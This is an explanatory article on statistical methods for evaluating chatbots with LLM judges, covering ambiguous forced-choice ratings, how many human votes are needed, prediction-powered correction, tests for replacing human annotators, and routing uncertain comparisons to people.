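|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 50 | 30 | 35–65 |
| Judge 1 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 50–50 |
| Judge 2 | 35 | 65 | 0 | 35–65 |

Judge 1 accepts the same answers as people do, but always chooses "yes" when it accepts both. Judge 2 never accepts both answers, yet it matches people's forced choices exactly, so a standard comparison would select Judge 2. Suppose a website hides any comment that at least half of people think could reasonably be called toxic. Based on people's full answers, it should hide this comment, as Judge 1 would, but Judge 2 would leave it up.

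The researchers looked for this effect in eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, such as judging toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. The models differed greatly in how they resolved unclear cases. On toxicity, Mistral Small made the decisions most consistent with people's when people could select several answers, but it ranked seventh of eight on forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's.

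This result depends on an assumption about which other answers the human raters would have accepted. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated this, using a range of values based on how the models behaved. The errors in selecting a judge were largest when many people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. Nobody knows how common that is among the real raters.

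Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters what to do in unclear cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, they recommend letting raters select several answers. When forced-choice ratings already exist, collecting both forced-choice and select-all-that-apply answers for about 100 items was enough to correct most of the problem in their simulations. If only forced-choice ratings are available, they suggest comparing the full distributions of ratings, because this usually led to better choices of judge than comparing majority labels.

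The experiments didn't include preferences between two responses, but the same problem could easily arise there. If 60 shoppers choose the long necklace response and 40 choose the short one, some of them may have been happy with either. Asking shoppers to call a tie whenever either response would be acceptable could separate them from those with a real preference. Without that instruction, a judge could predict the 60–40 split perfectly and still exaggerate how much people disagree.

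### Whose opinion the prediction describes

"70% of people prefer A" means little without a definition of "people", which could be everyone who uses a chatbot, one company's customers or a group of paid annotators. A judge trained on annotators' votes learns how annotators' opinions divide, and collecting more of their votes won't show whether customers' opinions divide the same way.

Even with the right population, a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how opinion divides. If 70% of people prefer A, the share in a random sample of ten will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and in a sample of 100 by less than 5. Lyu and colleagues cite a check on the items in ChaosNLI, where collecting 100 labels per item changed the majority label on 25% of the items from one source and 32% from another.

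Opinion may also change after the judge is trained. People who once liked long, heavily formatted responses may tire of them, but the judge will keep predicting the old share. An evaluator can check for this by collecting new votes on pairs where the judge predicts that 70% of voters will prefer one response. If only 58% of 200 new votes go to the predicted favourite, the gap is probably not due to chance. Either opinion has changed or the new voters differ from the old ones.

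Even when a judge accurately predicts the share of people who hold each preference, it doesn't identify which people hold it. Suppose a judge correctly predicts that 60% of shoppers prefer long responses to short ones and 60% prefer a formal tone to a casual one. If a chatbot follows the majority both times, anywhere from 40% to 80% of shoppers will disagree with at least one of its choices, depending on how much the two minorities overlap, which can't be determined from the predicted shares.

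A share also doesn't show why people preferred a response. The 40 shoppers who chose the short necklace response may have been in a hurry, or they may have disliked the numbered list. The chatbot could address the first problem by asking how much time they have, but the second would require a different layout.

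## How many human ratings are still needed beside a judge?

A developer needs some human ratings to know whether a judge's verdicts match people's, however good the judge is. Using a judge can reduce the number of ratings needed, but usually by less than half for preferences between chatbot responses. If two models are nearly equal, the developer may still have to collect hundreds.

### Why small differences need so many ratings

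Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing two models using human votes alone:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is how far a model's true win rate is from 50%. With n votes, a standard significance test at the 5% level has a 90% chance of detecting that one model is better.

| True win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 52% | 6,575 |

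If the win rate is half as far from 50%, the developer needs four times as many votes, because the effect of chance on a win rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes. The formula counts only votes that pick a winner, so if a third of raters call a tie, the developer needs about 1,100 ratings to get 731 such votes.

Lee looked at 34 pairs of models with at least 200 such votes each on Chatbot Arena. Half of the pairs were at least 32 percentage points from an even split, and a gap of 32 points takes only about 26 votes to detect. But six pairs were within ten points of an even split, and their median gap was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 votes to detect. An inconclusive result on a pair that close doesn't show that people like the two models equally.

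Choosing which prompts to spend the votes on doesn't help much. Lee proves that when every type of prompt is about equally informative, no way of dividing the votes does substantially better than spreading them in proportion to how common each type is. Lee also argues that a curated set of prompts makes differences easier to detect, because win rates varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench than on Chatbot Arena. But the evidence is mixed, because the median distance from an even split was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points).

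Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 votes first and putting the result into the formula. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, so the formula gives 731 votes for the full study. This estimate is very rough, because with 50 votes the true win rate could plausibly be from 42% to 70%. It seems safer to decide in advance what difference would matter and collect enough votes to detect it.

### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

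A developer can combine a few human votes with many judge verdicts through a method called prediction-powered inference:

corrected win rate = average judge score on many items + average of (human score − judge score) on a small sample

Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 10,000 prompts and X wins 64%. On another 200 prompts, X wins 58% according to human votes and 66% according to the judge. The judge overstated X's win rate by eight points on this sample, so the corrected win rate is 64 − 8 = 56%.

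*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for samples of any size, even if the judge is badly biased. However, the 200 prompts must be a random sample of the prompts the developer cares about, and the voters must represent the right population.

An estimate that is right on average can still be noisy. If the judge's scores are only loosely related to people's votes, the correction adds more noise than it removes, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge. A weight λ solves this problem:

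corrected win rate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge average on many items − judge average on the sample)

In the example, the judge gave X 66% on the sample but 64% overall, so the sample probably favored X slightly. A weight of 1 subtracts the full two-point difference and gives 56% again. A weight of 0.5 gives 57%, and a weight of 0, which leaves out the judge, gives 58%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, set out how much the best weight can achieve. With a very large number of judge scores, n human votes are worth as much as

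n / (1 − ρ²)

votes without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's votes. The judge's scores explain a share ρ² of the variation in the votes, and running the judge on more items can average that part away. Only more human votes can reduce the rest.

The table shows what this means for 200 votes. The agreement column assumes that there are no ties and that people and the judge each split their votes evenly between the models.

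| Correlation ρ | Agreement with individual votes | Value of each vote | What 200 votes are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 1.10 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.33 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 1.96 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5.26 | 1,053 |

In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of human preferences between chatbot responses. Under the same assumptions, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, so each human vote used with the judge is worth 1.16 votes without it. A study that needed 731 human votes without a judge would need about 630 with this one, or about 370 if the correlation were 0.7.

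Private reasons limit these savings. For a judge given only the text, the highest possible ρ² equals the kappa between two random people, because both measure how much of the variation in votes depends on the responses rather than the voter. If votes split evenly overall and two people agree on 65% of pairs, kappa is 0.30. Even a judge that predicted the exact split on every pair would then make 200 votes worth only 286 votes without a judge.

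The developer also has to estimate the correction separately for each model, since a judge may favour one model and penalise another. Correction is harder for leaderboards that use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most correction methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier votes, and extends the approach to rankings where it does.

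### The factor-of-two limit

Developers most want to test their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that in this situation a judge can at best double the value of the human labels, so the developer still needs at least half as many as without it. The theorem assumes that:

- people and the judge each score a response as 0 or 1;
- the judge's score matches the human score at least half of the time, but no more often than the model scores 1;
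- the developer samples items at random and wants an estimate that is right on average, using only the scores and not the content of the prompts.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 maths problems right. A judge marks 20 answers as wrong, including all ten that are wrong and ten that are right. It is correct about 90 answers, which makes it as accurate as the model. Its ρ² is 0.44, so each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. Another judge that marks every answer as right is also correct about 90 answers, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed because its score never changes.

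The limit on how much a judge can add to the value of each human label is higher if the judge is better than the model it evaluates. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each human label worth up to four. Having the judge give a probability instead of a 0 or 1 helps somewhat, but the standard correction still has a similar limit of two.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the most that a judge could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. On MMLU, with answers scored 0 or 1, adding a judge made each label worth less than two labels used alone, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, each label was also worth less than two for all six models that GPT-4 judged.

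The theorem doesn't fit subjective preference well. In a pairwise comparison, the model's score is its win rate, which measures how often people prefer its responses to those of particular rivals and isn't comparable to a judge's accuracy. If a model wins 55% of votes and the judge agrees with 70% of them, the second assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply. It would apply to a model that won 80% of votes with the same judge. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most close contests, which need the most ratings.

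In practice, a judge will rarely reduce the number of human votes needed by much more than half. Even a reduction of half requires the judge to agree with about 85% of individual votes when votes split evenly overall. GPT-4 roughly reached that level in 2023 when ties were excluded, but judges have mostly done much worse on questions of taste. If two people agree with each other on less than 75% of such pairs, no judge that sees only the text can reach 85%.

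### When can a judge replace a human rater?

Some developers want to stop collecting human ratings once they have shown that the judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this, which asks whether the judge represents a group of annotators as well as one of its own members does. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels them too.
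2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that person agrees with more of the remaining annotators.
3. The researcher counts how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Draws count for both.
4. A significance test checks whether the judge's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, which reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues allow 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
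5. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge does at least as well as one annotator on 80, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 85. The judge wins comfortably with an allowance of 20 points, but the same results aren't strong enough with an allowance of 10. Whether a judge passes can therefore depend on whether the researcher calls the annotators experts or crowd workers.

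Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them, sometimes only when the prompt included worked examples. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared chatbot responses. GPT-4o matched the majority label there 68% of the time but didn't significantly beat any of the three annotators.

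Small samples and disagreement among annotators both make the test harder to pass, so this result doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than a person. The MT-Bench sample had only 120 items, and with about two annotators per item, setting one aside often left only one to compare with.

The test also requires the same people to label all the items, which is unusual in preference data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the judge's, and measure how much agreement within the panel changes. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but handles several raters and missing labels. The judge passes if they can be confident that replacing a human label with the judge's doesn't increase disagreement by more than a tenth.

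With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). Picking the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised the figure to 47%, which is somewhat generous because several attempts give a judge more chances to pass by luck. Results depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed when rating sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating persuasiveness.

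Most of the datasets of preferences between AI outputs had an alpha below 0.2. Passing the test means little at that level, because the test makes a larger allowance when humans disagree more. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

### What a pass doesn't show

A judge can pass either test by following the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, by their measure, the ideal judge for categorical labels always gives the most common label, however large the minority. In 49 of the 71 passes found by Omar and colleagues, adding the judge raised agreement within the panel. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge may be better than another annotator, which is reasonable if the annotators are looking for one right answer. If the annotators have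 different tastes, higher agreement may only mean that the judge leaves out the minority's preferences.

Omar and colleagues offer two variants of the test for that situation. The first also fails judges that raise agreement too much, and the second runs the test separately within each group of annotators. They tried the second on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, with 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed with all the annotators pooled, but only one passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

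Passing also doesn't show that a judge will rank models correctly, because neither test checks whether its errors favour a particular model. Correction is safer for ranking because it measures the judge's error on each model, but it requires new human votes for each new model.

Neither test can detect mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators, such as rating a confident wrong answer too highly. A developer could also make a judge look good by choosing careless annotators, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

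### Which comparisons should go to people?

A developer can also measure the judge's confidence in each comparison, let it decide those above a threshold, and send the rest to people. To set the threshold, the developer checks the judge against human labels on a sample and finds the confidence level above which it agrees with people often enough, for example 85% of the time.

A judge's own confidence doesn't reliably show when people will agree with its verdict. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested a rule that accepted GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 85%. Over repeated random splits of the data, the accepted verdicts never reached 85% agreement with people on two of the four datasets, including HH-RLHF. Learning a confidence score from human labels and then choosing the threshold on a separate sample met the target much more reliably.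 The method also saves money by trying weaker models first and passing a comparison to a stronger one only when their confidence is too low.

These guarantees rely on the judge being less likely to disagree with people when it is more confident. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found that this relationship breaks down as the number of responses to choose from grows beyond two, and restored it by splitting the decision into two steps.

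Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the agreement rate on the comparisons that the judge keeps. Suppose a judge keeps 600 of 1,000 comparisons and agrees with people on 85% of those 600. It gets 90 wrong, and if all 90 errors favour the same model, they raise that model's win rate across the 1,000 comparisons by nine points. The developer can check for this by having people rate a random sample of the comparisons the judge kept and applying the correction formula to that sample.

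Dorner and colleagues note that leaving out the comparisons the judge is uncertain about, instead of sending them to people, can bias the results if it is uncertain more often about some models' responses than others'.

### Separating ignorance from disagreement

A judge may be uncertain because it lacks information about people's opinions, or because it correctly predicts that they will be divided. More human ratings help in the first case but only confirm the split in the second.

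*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two by treating the judge's prediction as a number of votes. Suppose the judge predicts that 60% of shoppers will prefer the long necklace response, and experience suggests that its predictions are worth about five votes. The prediction counts as three votes for the long response and two for the short one. If five real shoppers all choose the short response, the totals become three and seven, and the estimate for the long response falls to 30%.

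The number of votes behind an estimate shows how much there is still to learn. An estimate of 50% based on one vote for each response moves to 67% after one more vote for the long response. If it is based on 50 votes for each, it moves only to 50.5%. Both look equally uncertain to a system that sees only the 50%. Lail's formula divides that uncertainty into two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among people + what one more vote would reveal about the split

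Lail recommends sending people the items where the second part is largest.

Lail first tested this on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted how often each side would come up. The estimate of the judge's ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with its actual error and only 0.08 with how evenly the rolls were actually split among the sides. The judge's stated confidence was misleading, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no useful information and 15 when the description was informative enough to make its predictions almost perfect.

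The second test used 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, each with labels from 100 people. Lail gave the system between zero and ten of these labels per item, then compared ways of choosing which 10% of items should get more. Choosing by ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did almost as well, and the small difference could be due to chance.

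That happened because the system estimated the judge to be about equally reliable on every item, so the items differed almost only in how many labels they already had. The test therefore shows that continuing to ask people about items on which they are known to be divided is wasteful, but not that the system can identify which real items a judge gets wrong. Neither test used preferences between chatbot responses.

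For a developer who wants to know how opinions are split, the simple rule of labelling the items with the fewest labels first is probably good enough for now.
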